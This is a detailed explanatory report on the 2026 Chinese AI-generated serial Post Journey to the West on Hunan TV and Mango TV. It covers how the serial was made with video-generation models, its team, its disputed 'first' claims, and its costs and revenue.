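# AI-made drama in China: Post Journey to the West on Hunan TV and the micro-drama boom

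## What aired on Hunan TV, and what was first about it

*Post Journey to the West* (后西游记) is a Chinese fantasy serial in which generative AI models produced all the pictures and all the characters' performances. Hunan TV, a channel that reaches viewers across China, began showing it on the evening of Monday 31 August 2026. The streaming platform Mango TV, which produced the serial, released it the same day. AI-made drama was already common in China, but most of it was micro-dramas, serials in very short episodes that people watch mainly on their phones. The country's broadcasting regulator said in September 2026 that over 90% of the year's new micro-dramas were AI-made. *Post Journey to the West* instead had full-length episodes and an evening slot on ordinary television, and the Chinese press greeted it as a first.

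According to *中国首部AIGC长剧《后西游记》定档8月31日开播* (2026), an advance notice on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Mango TV would release the first chapter at 18:00 and Hunan TV would follow at 20:00, in its prime-time drama slot. Mango TV's paying members could watch two or three episodes early, depending on their subscription.

The drama used no filmed actors or physical sets. 刘 (2026), in *90万一集的AI长剧，如何炸出芒果130亿市值？*, a report for the business site Huxiu, attributes the visuals to versions 2.0 and 2.5 of Seedance, a video-generation model from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The director, Li Dongshen, said that human screenwriters developed the storylines and characters, as Chen (2026) reported for the Global Times in *China’s first full-length AI drama hits prime time*, and the crew used human voices instead of synthetic ones, partly to avoid copyright trouble. A Beijing Daily article,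 北京日报's *AI长剧首次登陆卫视黄金档，为何盯上西游IP？* (2026), describes the whole production as AI-generated, but that is true only of the visuals.

The first season is planned to have 30 episodes of about 40 minutes each. Only five aired in the first run, roughly 200 minutes in total, within a week and under the chapter title "Flower and Fruit Mountain" (花果山篇). In September the plan was to resume in the winter holiday, but Mango TV brought the second chapter, 战天宫篇 (roughly "Battle with Heaven"), forward to the National Day holiday at the start of October, according to *芒果超媒前三季度营收超93亿，AIGC重构公司估值逻辑* (2026), a report by the financial news organisation Yicai (第一财经). September accounts of a five-episode series waiting for winter are therefore out of date.

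### The story and where it comes from

*Journey to the West* is a 16th-century novel about a monk who travels to India to fetch Buddhist scriptures. His most famous companion is a rebellious monkey, Sun Wukong. Most people in China know the story from the book or the 1980s television version. *Post Journey to the West* opens 1,080 years after Sun Wukong attained sainthood. Parts of the scriptures have gone missing, and people misread what is left. On Flower and Fruit Mountain, Sun Wukong's old home, a stone has given birth to another monkey, Sun Xiaosheng.

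During a celebration on the mountain, ten elders vanish in front of the crowd. Sun Wukong's generation had struck their names out of the underworld's register of life and death, so they should have been immortal. Sun Xiaosheng sets out to learn why the register has failed, and his search takes him through the underworld and the heavenly court. The new pilgrims appear later in the season: a successor to the monk, the son of the pig Zhu Bajie, a disciple of the third companion, Sha, and another dragon horse. They go west again to recover what the first journey left incomplete.

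The series shares its Chinese title and its premise of misread scriptures and a second generation of pilgrims with a much older sequel to *Journey to the West*. An anonymous author wrote that forty-chapter novel some three or four centuries ago, around the end of the Ming dynasty and the beginning of the Qing, and it ranks as one of the three major sequels. Reports disagree about the series' source. Yicai Global's *China’s First AI-Generated Long Drama Makes Prime-Time TV Debut* (2026) describes the series as an original story that borrows the main characters of the 16th-century novel. Chen refers to an "iconic" novel of the Ming dynasty and mentions no sequel.

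In 余 (2026), *专访《后西游记》导演李东珅*, an interview for Southern Metropolis Daily, the director, Li, describes looking through the Chinese classics for something to dramatise, finding the sequel and taking its premise as a starting point. The series follows the sequel loosely, adding hints and loose threads from *Journey to the West* itself, according to 艾 (2026), *西游宇宙”更新！“边审边播”版《后西游记》定档*, a report for the Yangcheng Evening News. Li's team also changed the chief villain during production, from the Bull Demon King to the Macaque King. The series can fairly be called "original" only in the sense that it does not retell the 16th-century book.

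English-language reports also use different titles for the same series. Chen calls it *Beyond Wukong*, Yicai Global calls it *Journey to the West: The Sequel*, and TechNode's *China’s first AIGC long-form drama debuts on Mango TV and Hunan TV* (2026) uses *The Later Journey to the West*.

Choosing a myth had practical advantages, according to Zhang Shule, an entertainment-industry analyst interviewed by 北京日报. Zhang said that AI models tend to give realistic humans stiff expressions, a fault that a mythical creature's face hides like a mask. The *Journey to the West* stories also move from one self-contained stop to the next, as in a road film, which Zhang said avoids some of the continuity that the models handle badly. If that is right, the series is a favourable case for AI drama, and its success would be weak evidence that AI could make a good hospital drama or family saga.

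### The channel, the platform and the regulator

Each Chinese province has its own broadcaster, which runs local channels and usually one flagship satellite channel that reaches the whole country. Hunan is an inland province in the south, but its satellite channel, Hunan TV, is a major national broadcaster with a particular following among younger viewers. Prime time on such a channel is limited, so whatever Hunan TV shows at eight in the evening displaces another drama, whereas a streaming platform can add a title without dropping one.

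That is why analysts at the brokerage Dongfang Securities read the broadcast as a sign that mainstream channels were starting to accept AI-generated content, or AIGC, the Chinese industry's term. There is some truth in this, but Hunan TV and Mango TV both belong to Hunan Broadcasting System, the province's state broadcasting group. Mango TV's immediate parent is Mango Excellent Media, a listed company whose shares were bought by investors who wanted to bet on the series. A new AI content unit within Mango TV produced the series and hired an outside company, Bojing Culture, to carry out the work. Because Hunan TV gave the slot to a project from its own group, the broadcast is much weaker evidence of acceptance than a bid from another province's channel would have been.

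The National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA) oversees all of them. It regulates broadcasting and online video, issues policy for the industry, and decides through its review system what may air. Producers normally had to submit a finished serial for review before the first episode could air, but *Post Journey to the West* aired in parts under a newer policy, the "21 Measures" of August 2025. The National Film Administration regulates cinema films.

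### Long dramas, micro-dramas and generated video

In Chinese usage, a long drama is a television serial with full-length episodes, here about 40 minutes each. A micro-drama has episodes of under 20 minutes, often only a few minutes long. A viewer who spends 40 minutes with a character has time to notice that a face has changed between scenes, or that the character's grief hasn't built up as it should have over half an hour. 刘 describes long drama as the hard bone of AI production, saying that platforms and studios had talked about it for two years but completed very few projects, while AI micro-dramas were everywhere.

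The series' pictures were made with image-to-video generation. A worker gives a model a still picture, such as a monkey on a ledge, and a written instruction, such as to make it turn and leap, and the model produces a short matching clip. Such models learn from large collections of video how things look and move. They typically start from random noise and refine it step by step into frames that fit both the picture and the words. The still is used to fix the face, fur and costume, because a model working from words alone would be liable to produce a slightly different monkey for every shot. According to Mango Excellent Media, the art department supplied reference pictures of characters and settings, and the AI team worked from these, first generating stills from text and then clips from the stills.

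Editors thus joined many clips to make each 40-minute episode. 刘 reports that the team limited each 30-second piece of generated material to between one and three shots, because longer and busier clips tended to go wrong. The episodes' coherence came in large part from the screenwriters and editors, but Dongfang Securities credited the video models, taking the running time as confirmation that they could keep characters consistent and a plot coherent over long content.

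### Testing the word "first"

IT之家 called the series China's first AIGC long drama, while 余 and the Beijing Daily made the narrower claim that it was the first such drama to air on a satellite channel. TechNode was more cautious, saying only that the series "is billed as" the first to reach a satellite audience. All of them limit the claim to China. A worldwide claim would be wrong, because in India the streaming service JioHotstar and the television channel Star Plus had begun showing *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, an AI-made serial of the Hindu epic, in October 2025.

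*Post Journey to the West* was not the first AI-made series on Chinese television, so the claim that it was first is false without the word "long". The state broadcaster CCTV began showing *Qianqiu Shisong* (千秋诗颂), an AI animation about classical Chinese poems, in February 2024, but it was a set of short films rather than a long drama. AI-made serials had also won official approval well before August 2026. CRI Online's *AI Mini Series Mei Hou Wang (The Monkey King) Wins National-Level Award* (2025) reported a national prize in November 2025 for a short-episode *Monkey King*, which has the same hero as *Post Journey to the West*.

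The word "long" also needs qualifying, because longer single works already existed. On 23 July 2026 the streaming platform iQIYI released a film of more than 60 minutes, *Qitan: Paper Blade Across the Wasteland* (奇谭：纸刃渡荒墟), which draws on Chinese supernatural folklore. TechNode's *iQIYI launches China’s first licensed AIGC online story film* (2026) describes a team of just over 20 people who used AI from the first concepts to post-production and created more than 200 characters and other visual assets. In its English release, iQIYI (2026) gave the film a different title, *Mystic Tales: The Spider Lady's Vendetta*, and called it China's first AIGC internet feature to come out under an official distribution licence for online dramas and films. An earlier AI film that appeared online without such a licence would not contradict that claim.

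*Sanxingdui: Future Memories*, a 90-minute science-fiction film from the studio Bona, is longer still and was also made with ByteDance's video tools. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reported that the National Film Administration cleared it for cinemas in April 2026. In 2025, Li Dongshen also used AI to make 台湾岛纪, a documentary of about 150 minutes on the history of Taiwan. All of these run longer than a single episode of *Post Journey to the West*, but none is a drama serial, in which the same characters have to carry a story from one full-length episode to the next.

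The Bona film is officially classified as animation because the authorities had yet to create a separate category for films like it. *Post Journey to the West* has no actors or camera footage either, so by the same reasoning it would be a long animated serial in a slot that Hunan TV keeps for dramas. Li resists the comparison, and told 余 that the monkeys simply look like monkeys, rather than like actors in make-up or computer-modelled or cartoon animals. That describes the show's style but doesn't settle its category. Hunan TV scheduled and promoted the series as a drama.

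The broadest Chinese claim, that no long AI drama had appeared anywhere in the country before, may well be true, but it is hard to check. Streaming platforms release far more than satellite channels do, and the "very few" completed projects could include an earlier one. Every precedent here is consistent with the narrower claim that *Post Journey to the West* was the first serial with full-length episodes and wholly AI-generated pictures and performances to air as a prime-time drama on a Chinese satellite channel.

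## How the series was made

Lu Haibo, Mango TV's chief technology officer, has a favourite shot in the series, in which the old monkey Tongbi comes down a muddy slope in heavy rain with the newborn Sun Xiaosheng in his arms. A character in an action scene would normally jump or steady himself with a hand. Tongbi has no hand free, so he slides through the mud on his body and then gets up. 刘 (2026) reported Lu's choice in *90万一集的AI长剧，凭什么让芒果市值五天暴涨133亿*, the news site Ifeng's reprint of the Huxiu article. Lu said the movement touched him because it came from the simple human experience of an old person instinctively protecting the child they are holding.

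The slide was not filmed with a camera. A scene like it went from a writer to artists, then to people who prompted a video model and sorted through the results, then to editors and voice actors, and finally to the director for approval. Nearly everything known about these steps comes from the director, Lu and their colleagues, who have a stake in the method.

### The script and the pictures

The director, Li Dongshen, also wrote the screenplay. He had spent about 16 years on historical documentaries, and this was his first drama. Chen reported that Li said at an event that no AI model was mature enough to write a screenplay on its own. Li told 余 that people would have to keep writing screenplays for a while, though probably not for long.

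People wrote the script, but they took at least one large idea from what the model happened to produce. In 证券时报's *对话主创团队｜芒果超媒落地首部上星AIGC长剧 《后西游记》打开新空间*, an interview with the makers for the business newspaper Securities Times, Li recalled an AI-generated crowd scene in which one character came across as a much more vivid villain than the one in the script, so Li made that character the chief villain. This is presumably how the Macaque King replaced the Bull Demon King.

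They also left the script open to changes. A conventional crew fixes its script before shooting because later changes are expensive, and Li said that AI had removed most of that pressure. He told 杨 (2026), in the Beijing News interview *《后西游记》立项到播出仅3个月，导演：会根据观众反馈调整剧情*, that he still had no complete set of scripts for the season when the first episodes aired.

Work on a scene began with a brief from Li. In *国内第一部AI长剧导演回应* (2026), an interview with 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), he described the directing and writing group as a hub that sent instructions to the art group, which supplied the group that generated the video. Mango Excellent Media told investors that the director's role was to set the emotional tone, according to 北京日报. For the muddy slope scene, that would mean establishing the old monkey's fear for the child before deciding how the slope should look.

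The art group responded with pictures of settings and with character sheets, the reference pictures that show a model what a character looks like. Li wanted realistic monkeys, and he told Yang that earlier productions had no way to create them. His team then exaggerated some features, giving the young Sun Xiaosheng large eyes and a comic companion, the Little Fat Monkey, a round body and an oversized mouth and eyes. Tongbi stoops, as monkeys do when they walk. But Sun Xiaosheng was meant to look spirited, so the operators had to add a line to his prompts telling the model not to make him stoop too much.

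The second chapter goes through the underworld and up to heaven. The artists based the moon goddess Chang'e's dress on Tang dynasty paintings and figurines, and the Four Heavenly Kings on the murals of Fahai Temple in Beijing, according to 紫牛新闻's *《后西游记》收官，AIGC如何赋能东方神话故事？* (2026), a report from the Yangtse Evening Post. They laid out heaven as a human body, with its 24 levels arranged like the bones of a spine.

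By the time the series aired, the team had stored 109 characters and 143 settings on Mango's production platform. Some were for later chapters, so the totals cover more than the first five episodes. Mango calls them assets and expects to reuse them in a second season, but Li told Yang that to him they are simply pictures. The team also used real people's faces as references for the generated ones, to keep the rights traceable.

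### From a still to a usable clip

The generation group divided each scene into smaller scenes and camera framings. According to 证券时报, the makers planned a "fixed frame" for roughly every 15 seconds, specifying who was present, where they were and how the picture was composed. The model then generated the movement from one frame to the next. Similarly, in hand-drawn animation, a senior artist draws the key poses and assistants fill in the drawings between them. But Seedance also generated much of the acting. Li told 余 that his team had made every character sheet, but that the model produced many expressions and gestures he hadn't expected, and he kept the ones he liked.

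A generation operator prompts the model, looks at the clip, changes something and tries again, often many times, to get an unexpectedly good result. The same prompt can produce a different clip each time. The industry calls this worker a *chouka shi* (抽卡师), or "card drawer", which recalls phone games in which players pay for random draws and hope for a rare card. For a big fight, the team might generate about an hour of material to get one usable minute.

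Li told Tencent Tech's *对话导演李东珅* (2026) that the team also broke complicated scenes into small tasks, gave them to different people and combined the results. If part of the picture came out wrong, someone could repair that part, often with AI. The team worked on several batches of material at once, not always in script order. Film crews also shoot out of order, but their actors know what happened to their characters in the previous scene, whereas a clip model has only the picture and words that the operator gives it.

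A cinematographer will tell a director that a shot cannot work, but the model generates a clip even when the instruction is illogical, Li said, according to Chen. Somebody therefore has to reject the clips that make no sense. Early in production, Li watched large numbers of clips every day and checked that colour and taste were consistent across the generation groups, because a very gifted individual working alone would have broken the continuity. He later had fewer clips to judge because, he said, the team had found better ways of communicating with the model.

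Li would not say what those ways were. When Tencent Tech asked, he called them his core competitive advantage. He told 中国新闻周刊 that they were mostly a matter of feeling, like knowing how to talk to a particular friend, and that turning them into rules would make them rigid. This is awkward for Mango TV because unwritten methods are hard to pass on, and Ren Xu, who runs its AI content centre, has said that one purpose of the series was to establish a standard workflow that other teams could repeat.

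### Voices, lips and the last 60%

Editors assembled the approved clips by hand, and human performers voiced the characters. Generated clips still needed work before Hunan TV could broadcast them. 刘 lists the usual defects: lips out of sync with the words, resolution that is too low, flaws in the middle of a movement, and long shots that need further correction.

Matching the characters' lips to the recorded voices was particularly difficult because the characters were animals. Lip-sync software is mostly trained on human faces, and a monkey's muzzle opens differently. Lu told 证券时报 that his engineers had trained a separate model for animal characters. The team also used upscaling software, which enlarges a picture and adds plausible fine detail, so that clips would look good enough on a large television. Li had the final say on the finished material.

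Most of these tools are in Lingchuang (芒果灵创), Mango TV's production platform. Seedance turns a still into a moving clip, while Lingchuang lets a large team store its characters and settings, share work, choose between models and allocate computing time. It also includes the finishing tools. 第一财经's *芒果超媒：AI长剧《后西游记》依托芒果灵创AIGC平台制作* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that the platform has more than 40 models and 80 functions. Many of the models come from other companies. Lu's policy is to use what other companies already do well and build only what they lack. His engineers have built more than ten specialised models for things such as costume, props and settings.

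Some of Lingchuang's additions give the operator control that a written prompt cannot. One is a skeleton that determines how a body bends, which helps stop limbs from passing through each other. Another lets the operator set the angle of a virtual camera. The platform also has several layers of content checks built to broadcasting standards. It connects directly to the transmission systems of Hunan TV and Mango TV, which a producer filling an eight o'clock slot needs but a general video tool has little reason to offer.

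Li first encountered the platform, then called Shanhai, in 2025 while preparing his documentary on Taiwan. At first he doubted that a traditional media company could make a good AI tool. Mango sent engineers to generate the video for him, but he told Tencent Tech that he threw all of it away and started again himself. By 2026, Lingchuang's engineers were working in the same building as directors and producers, and they upgraded the platform at least every two weeks during production. Engineers from Seedance also worked alongside the team. Few other studios could expect that much help, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that the workflow is ready for general use.

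Lu told Liu that generation in the narrow sense might account for only 40% of professional production. He said the other 60% is managing assets, coordinating people, controlling costs, correcting edits, improving picture quality, lip-syncing and checking content. He was talking about professional work in general, and he did not say whether the percentages measure hours, money, difficulty or something else. Lu also has a commercial interest, because Lingchuang has been open to outside customers since September 2025 and he wants his department to become one of the company's three largest earners. The estimate is best taken as an informed executive's rough guess. The list of tasks is more persuasive than the number, because every item corresponds to a defect or delay that the team had to deal with.

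### Who did the work

All the accounts put the team at roughly 100 people, but they disagree about what those people did.

| Account | Whole team | Art | Generation | Production office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 刘 | Nearly 100, about 70 of them in core production | About 15 | Seven groups of three or four, with seven AI directors | No figure |
| Tencent Tech | Over 100 | Over 30 | Over 50 generation operators | 2 |
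| 余 | Over 100 | Over 30 | Over 60 operators or "AIGC directors" | 2 |
| 证券时报 | About 100 | No figure | No figure | 3 |

The seven groups in the first row total 21 to 28 people, or at most 35 if the AI directors were additional. Li's figures in the next two rows are about twice as high, and so is his count of artists. The numbers would agree if Li counted everyone who ever generated a clip and 刘 counted only the standing groups, but this is a guess. Even with 35 people in the generation groups, the first row's 15 artists leave about 20 of the 70 core posts unexplained. Li's artists, operators and production staff, by contrast, leave very few places for editors, sound staff and the algorithm engineers he also mentioned to 余.

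The difference matters for Lu's estimate because the people generating video made up about a quarter of the team on one count and more than half on the other.

The job titles are also imprecise. Huang Dou, a member of the production team, told 刘 that people in the seven groups did much more than draw cards. They planned shots, wrote prompts, judged emotion and plot, and selected the material. Most of the core members had studied at film, media or art schools, including the Beijing Film Academy. Li's "over 50 generation operators" may well be the same sort of people with a more modest title. Li expects the work to divide further, with one person writing a certain type of prompt and another only generating clips. He said he would add staff for this reason but keep the crew well below conventional size, according to 刘宗智 (2026), *AI长剧后西游记创作团队仅约百人*, a report for the Qilu Evening News.

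A hundred people is a small crew for a fantasy serial, but Li's interviewer at Tencent Tech said outsiders imagine only three to five "card drawers". Li attributes much of the difference to the artists. He said many AI teams consist mainly of operators, editors and voice performers, and stay small because they accept lower picture quality.

### The missing tail

One mistake held the team up for about ten days. Sun Xiaosheng had moved and reacted naturally as a child. Towards the end of the fourth episode he comes out of Water Curtain Cave fully grown, and in the fifth he wears armour and carries the golden staff. In the clips of him as an adult, his face was stiff and his movements were wooden, although the operators were using the same model and prompts as before.

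The team suspected that armour was making the grown Sun Xiaosheng move badly, but Li told Tencent Tech that removing it did not improve his movement. 刘 reports that they also rewrote the prompts, swapped the reference pictures and even specified how individual facial muscles should move. Li then noticed that the character had no tail, which the artists had forgotten when they drew him in clothes. They added a small one to the character sheet, and Li says this fixed the problem.

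Li believes the model treated the tailless figure as a human actor dressed as a monkey. Such actors wear facial prosthetics that hardly move, so the model produced a face that hardly moved. He thinks adding a tail made the model treat the figure as a real monkey and show it behaving like one.

This is the team's explanation, not the result of a controlled test. Li describes ten days of trial and error. A redrawn character sheet can differ from the old one in other ways, and clips vary between attempts anyway. A proper test would use the same prompts to generate many clips from two sheets identical except for the tail, then have people rate the stiffness without knowing which sheet produced each clip.

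The explanation is still plausible. Video models learn from existing footage, and Chinese television has shown actors in fur and armour playing the Monkey King for decades. An upright, armoured monkey without a tail looks a lot like one of them. A model could reproduce the way those actors move from that resemblance alone, without having learned what a prosthetic is. Removing the armour should then have helped a little, but Li says it didn't, which is weak evidence against this version of the explanation.

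The model used the whole picture, including an omission that no one on the team had noticed, and returned a clip without any sign that something was wrong. The team didn't know where to look, and spent most of ten days' work on the words and the costume when the fault was in the anatomy. Li calls the model an intelligent partner with its own understanding, and at one point even a kind of superhuman, but the episode can be explained without such strong claims.

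### What the team gave up and what it did again

The team dealt with other failures by changing its production plan instead of correcting the images. For example, it limited each 30-second clip to one to three shots. Huang Dou told 刘 that scenery tended to end up in the wrong place in longer, busier clips, a clear bottleneck in current video models. The limit also left spare footage where the editors wanted to cut, so they made most of the transitions between shots themselves instead of leaving them to the model. The limit works, but it requires editors to do work that a better model might do.

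For a wide shot of the monkeys on Flower and Fruit Mountain, Li wanted the smeared, slow-shutter look that the Hong Kong director Wong Kar-wai made famous, in which moving figures leave trails across the frame. After several failed attempts, the team instead used close-ups of the main characters, with the sun and moon wheeling behind them. Huang Dou thought this suited an Eastern myth better. That may be true, but the close-ups were the second choice, and the failure conflicts with Li's claim to 余 that there is currently no scene AI cannot achieve. On this evidence, AI cannot achieve some scenes with a reasonable amount of effort, and the team learned to write the script to avoid them.

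The largest piece of rework was the opening. The team finished the first two episodes, more than 80 minutes of drama, then remade them from scratch because, Li said, the emotional and narrative logic were both wrong. A conventional production with the same problem would probably have tried to fix the episodes in editing, because a reshoot means bringing back the actors and rebuilding the sets. Li's team had to do neither, so it could make full episodes to find out whether the story worked.

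They still had little time. In *AI长剧进入剧场化时代，芒果TV野心不止《后西游记》*, an interview with the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), Ren said that a sample in early June had fallen short and that the first episode only came together in mid-June.

The team continued to remake episodes in the second chapter. In early September, Li told 杨 that another ten episodes were finished and ready to air. A month later, 紫牛新闻 reported that his team had made the five episodes of the second chapter in 20 days and had redone three and a half episodes in response to viewers' comments. Both statements can be true only if "finished" episodes went back into production.

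The team began with Seedance 2.0, and the arrival of version 2.5 during production created another problem. Ren said that footage from the two versions does not match well, because the same material has a visibly different texture in 2.5. The team had to choose between a consistent look and a better one, and Lu admitted to 证券时报 that the sharpness of some material was unstable. Ren accepts that newer models will make the early episodes look dated, and says that the team will keep updating its stored characters as the models change. A second season may therefore be unable to reuse the 109 characters unchanged.

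### Why a monkey

Li told 中国新闻周刊 that he chose *Journey to the West* because screen versions of it had almost never failed and the Chinese public was very tolerant of new treatments. The first claim is overstated, and the second is hard to reconcile with his prediction in the same interview that objections to using the classic would be one of the three main kinds of bad review. Ren's more modest explanation is that a famous, out-of-copyright story saves the audience from having to learn a new world.

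The production supports part of the analyst Zhang Shule's technical case. A mythical face may well mask stiff expressions, since nobody knows exactly how a talking monkey's face should move. But this didn't work for the grown-up Sun Xiaosheng, whom the team found painful to watch even though he was still a monkey. The animal cast also created work that human characters would not have, since Mango's engineers had to train a model just to move the muzzles.

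The first five episodes take place largely around Flower and Fruit Mountain, before the pilgrims set out, so Zhang's point that a journey in separate stops hides weak continuity does not fit them well. The road-film structure may help more in the later chapters.

Li does not think that AI suits every subject. He told Tencent Tech that he would film the documentary he has long wanted to make about people with depression, because generating it would cost more and be less direct. Mango is less cautious. On 30 September it announced an AI-made drama for Hunan TV and Mango TV about Xin Zhui, a noblewoman of the Western Han dynasty, and it says it also plans long dramas with lifelike human characters. These dramas will test Zhang's argument much better than another season about monkey characters could.

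### What remained unsolved

Lu admitted to 刘 that fine facial expressions were still not subtle enough and that complex movements often went wrong. Li told 余 that the eyes were a particular problem. Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, told Chen that the small expressions were stiff and the emotions developed in a formulaic way.

The two insiders disagree about consistency. Lu said that keeping a scene stable over a long stretch still needed work. Li told Tencent Tech that keeping characters and settings the same was no longer the hardest problem, and that nobody had solved how to show an emotion developing. Lu may have been referring to single long clips, and Li to episodes edited together from short ones.

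Li's problem follows from the way the team worked. A character sheet can keep the face, fur, tail and other features the artist has drawn consistent from one clip to the next, but it doesn't record what the character has just been through. If Tongbi has to speak to another monkey at the bottom of the slope, an actor would deliver the line out of breath and still frightened for the child. The operator who generates the next clip starts from a new still and has to add the fright and breathlessness deliberately, at the right strength, then do the same for the clip after that. A 40-minute episode requires a great many of these small judgements from several groups of people, and a mistake in any one of them can leave a character suddenly calm.

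## What the series cost and whether it can make money

Most of the budget went on the people who made those small judgements. Li told 刘 that each 40-minute episode had a total budget of about 900,000 yuan, which works out at about 22,500 yuan a minute. A fifth to a quarter of the budget, or 180,000 to 225,000 yuan, was for computing. The remaining 700,000 yuan or so went mainly on the crew's pay and living expenses, as he explained to 余.

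These figures are reasonably consistent. By early September the team had made about 15 episodes' worth of material in three months, which would have cost 13.5 million yuan. Excluding computing, that is roughly 35,000 yuan a month for each of 100 people, including food and lodging, which a skilled crew could plausibly cost.

Li has not said whether the 900,000 yuan covers the discarded versions of the first two episodes, the engineers who worked alongside his team, or any share of the cost of building Lingchuang. According to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), Mango Excellent Media (芒果超媒) spent about 160 million yuan on research and development of every kind in the first half of the year, and 1% of that would pay for nearly two episodes.

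Tencent Tech gave the total cost of the series as 27 million yuan, which is 30 episodes at 900,000 yuan each. This is a projection, because most of the season did not yet exist. Li told Yu that he could not estimate the final cost while the work was unfinished and the price of computing might still change.

That price has both risen and fallen. When Li's team made the Taiwan documentary in 2025, one attempt at a clip could cost a few tenths of a yuan. By September 2026, 刘 reports, an attempt with a newer model cost from just over ten yuan to several tens of yuan, and more than 100 yuan in 4K, the sharpest common picture format. The team began to set a computing budget for each scene and limit repeated attempts. Meanwhile, the model companies were undercutting one another, and the price of lower-resolution 2K video had fallen to 0.8 yuan a second, according to IT时报's *一部AI剧带飞芒果超媒，两天涨40%，《后西游记》凭什么？*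 (2026).

Cai Huaijun, the chairman of Mango Excellent Media, told National Business Daily that he expects later episodes to be cheaper because the team can reuse its stored characters and settings (毕, 2026, *独家｜《后西游记》成本仅为同类S级真人剧几分之一*). Reuse should save the artists time, but operators still have to generate and sort clips for every new minute, and performers still have to voice it. Much of the budget would therefore recur.

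### Cheaper than what?

How much cheaper the series was than a conventional one depends on which conventional series it is compared with. Many reports say it cost a tenth as much. Chinese platforms grade their projects, with S for big productions and S+ for the biggest. In the 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道) report *芒果超媒董事长蔡怀军* (2026), Mango Excellent Media's chairman, Cai Huaijun, put the cost at an eighth to a tenth of a top-tier S+ costume drama's, and at "a fraction" (几分之一) of a comparable S-grade live-action series'. The Chinese phrase means "one part in several", which could be a third or a ninth. In October, 第一财经 put it at about 20%.

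Both of Cai's comparisons can be right, since they refer to different grades of drama. They imply that an S-grade episode costs 4.5 million yuan, of which 900,000 is 20%, and that an S+ episode costs 7.2 million to 9 million yuan, of which 900,000 is an eighth to a tenth.

Li based his own figure of "under a tenth" on animation, telling Yang that live action was hard to compare because the standard of production was different. He put a middling animated film at 1 million yuan a minute or more, and an animated series at about 30% of that, or 300,000 yuan. *Post Journey to the West* cost 7.5% as much. But at Li's price for an animated series, a 40-minute episode would cost 12 million yuan, well above even the S+ costume drama. Li was comparing the series with what the same pictures would cost without AI, and a broadcaster without AI would probably have made something cheaper.

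Tencent Tech combines the two comparisons, saying the series cost a tenth as much as an S-grade myth drama or a traditional animated series. Mango's own chairman claims a smaller saving over S-grade drama.

The series was expensive for an AI production. COL, a Chinese online publisher that also makes AI dramas, says it can make a 120-minute AI film for under 500,000 yuan, according to 第一财经's rating column *壹评级* (2026). That is less than 4,200 yuan a minute, under a fifth of the rate for *Post Journey to the West*. An amateur in Shaanxi told IT时报 that she made a 50-episode micro-drama in two months for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan. Her episodes ran for about 150 seconds, so she spent at most 160 yuan a minute. These productions are very different from one another. Yicai Global reported that a manager at Mango Excellent Media told investors AI's savings depend on the type of project, the production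 standard and how much of the work AI does.

### The three-minute fight

The most striking saving was on a fight of about three minutes in the third episode, in which Tongbi takes his revenge. Li told 杨 that the scene cost 20,000 to 30,000 yuan and would have cost 4 to 5 million by any earlier method. He told 刘 that it cost 30,000 to 40,000 yuan, against about 4 million for a conventional version, a price he got from producers and directors at leading companies. A conventional shoot would have required building sets and filming repeatedly, perhaps for more than a week.

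On these figures, AI made the fight 100 to 250 times cheaper. The proportional saving across the whole series cannot have been as large, because a conventional version of the season would then cost at least 2.7 billion yuan, ten times as much as Cai's top-tier costume drama.

The scene is also suspiciously cheap compared with the series average. Three minutes cost 67,500 yuan on average, and a big fight should cost more than a conversation. When Tencent Tech's interviewers told Li that the two figures did not match, he repeated both without explaining the difference.

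He may have been counting only the computing. If each usable minute took about an hour of generated material, the fight would need 180 minutes of that material. If every clip lasted 30 seconds, the operators would have generated 360 clips.

| Price per clip | Cost of 360 clips | Compared with the 20,000 to 40,000 yuan Li quoted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yuan | 3,600 yuan | Far below |
| 50 yuan | 18,000 yuan | Just below |
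| 100 yuan | 36,000 yuan | Near the top of the range |

At the 2K price reported in IT时报, each clip costs 24 yuan and the fight costs 8,640 yuan. But at 50 to 100 yuan a clip, computing would take up most or all of Li's figure, leaving little or nothing for the artists, operators and editors. In that case, Li would be comparing the computing cost of one version with the total cost of the other.

The 50-yuan price is also roughly consistent with the budget for a whole episode. If all 40 minutes had needed as many attempts as a heavy fight scene, the team would have generated 4,800 clips for 240,000 yuan, slightly more than the reported computing cost. Quieter scenes presumably needed fewer attempts, but the computing budget may have covered still pictures and finishing work too.

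### How long it took

刘 dates the idea for the series to March 2026 and the project's approval to April. The series aired on 31 August, at least four months after approval. The "three months" in many headlines is better understood as the period of intensive production from June to August, which fits Ren's account that the first episode came together only in mid-June.

Those three months produced about half a season. Li told 杨 that the team had made 15 episodes' worth, but told 余 16 or 17. The team may have made more between the two interviews, or Li may have counted the two opening episodes that the team threw away, which would bring the total to 17.

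Cai told 毕 that Mango had generated all 30 episodes, and that the time from planning to release was 70% shorter than for 3D animation. But according to the same article, Mango would still be making the other 25 while the series aired. The 70% figure is therefore not a fair comparison, because it sets a series that had released five episodes against a finished animated one. At the summer's pace, 30 episodes would take about six months to produce, or nine including preparation from March to May. That is still faster than the one to two years 刘 gives for a conventional drama, but by much less than the headlines suggest.

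### Where the money could come from

Mango TV, which paid for the series, earns money from subscribers, advertisers and telecom or cable operators. In the first half of 2026, subscriptions brought in 1.933 billion yuan and advertising 1.684 billion, according to Mango Excellent Media's half-year report. The operators, which share with it what their customers pay to watch programmes on demand, contributed another 845 million. The group also sells merchandise through its online shop, Xiaomang.

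The season's projected cost is about 1.4% of half a year's subscription income, but the series makes money from subscriptions only if it attracts people who would not otherwise have paid or keeps people who would have left. Cai told 毕 that more men had signed up than the company expected. That would be valuable to Mango TV because about 70% of its existing users are women, as 刘 notes. But Cai gave no numbers, and someone who subscribes for a month to watch five episodes brings in far less than someone who stays for a year.

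Mango needs new subscribers. Its subscription revenue fell 22.6% in the first half of the year, according to *芒果超媒(300413)三季报点评* (杨, 杨 and 马, 2026), a research note from the brokerage CSC Financial. The company's net profit fell almost 74% over the same period, to 202 million yuan. It blamed the timing of its big dramas, changes in its deals with distributors, investment losses, and content costs that did not fall with its income.

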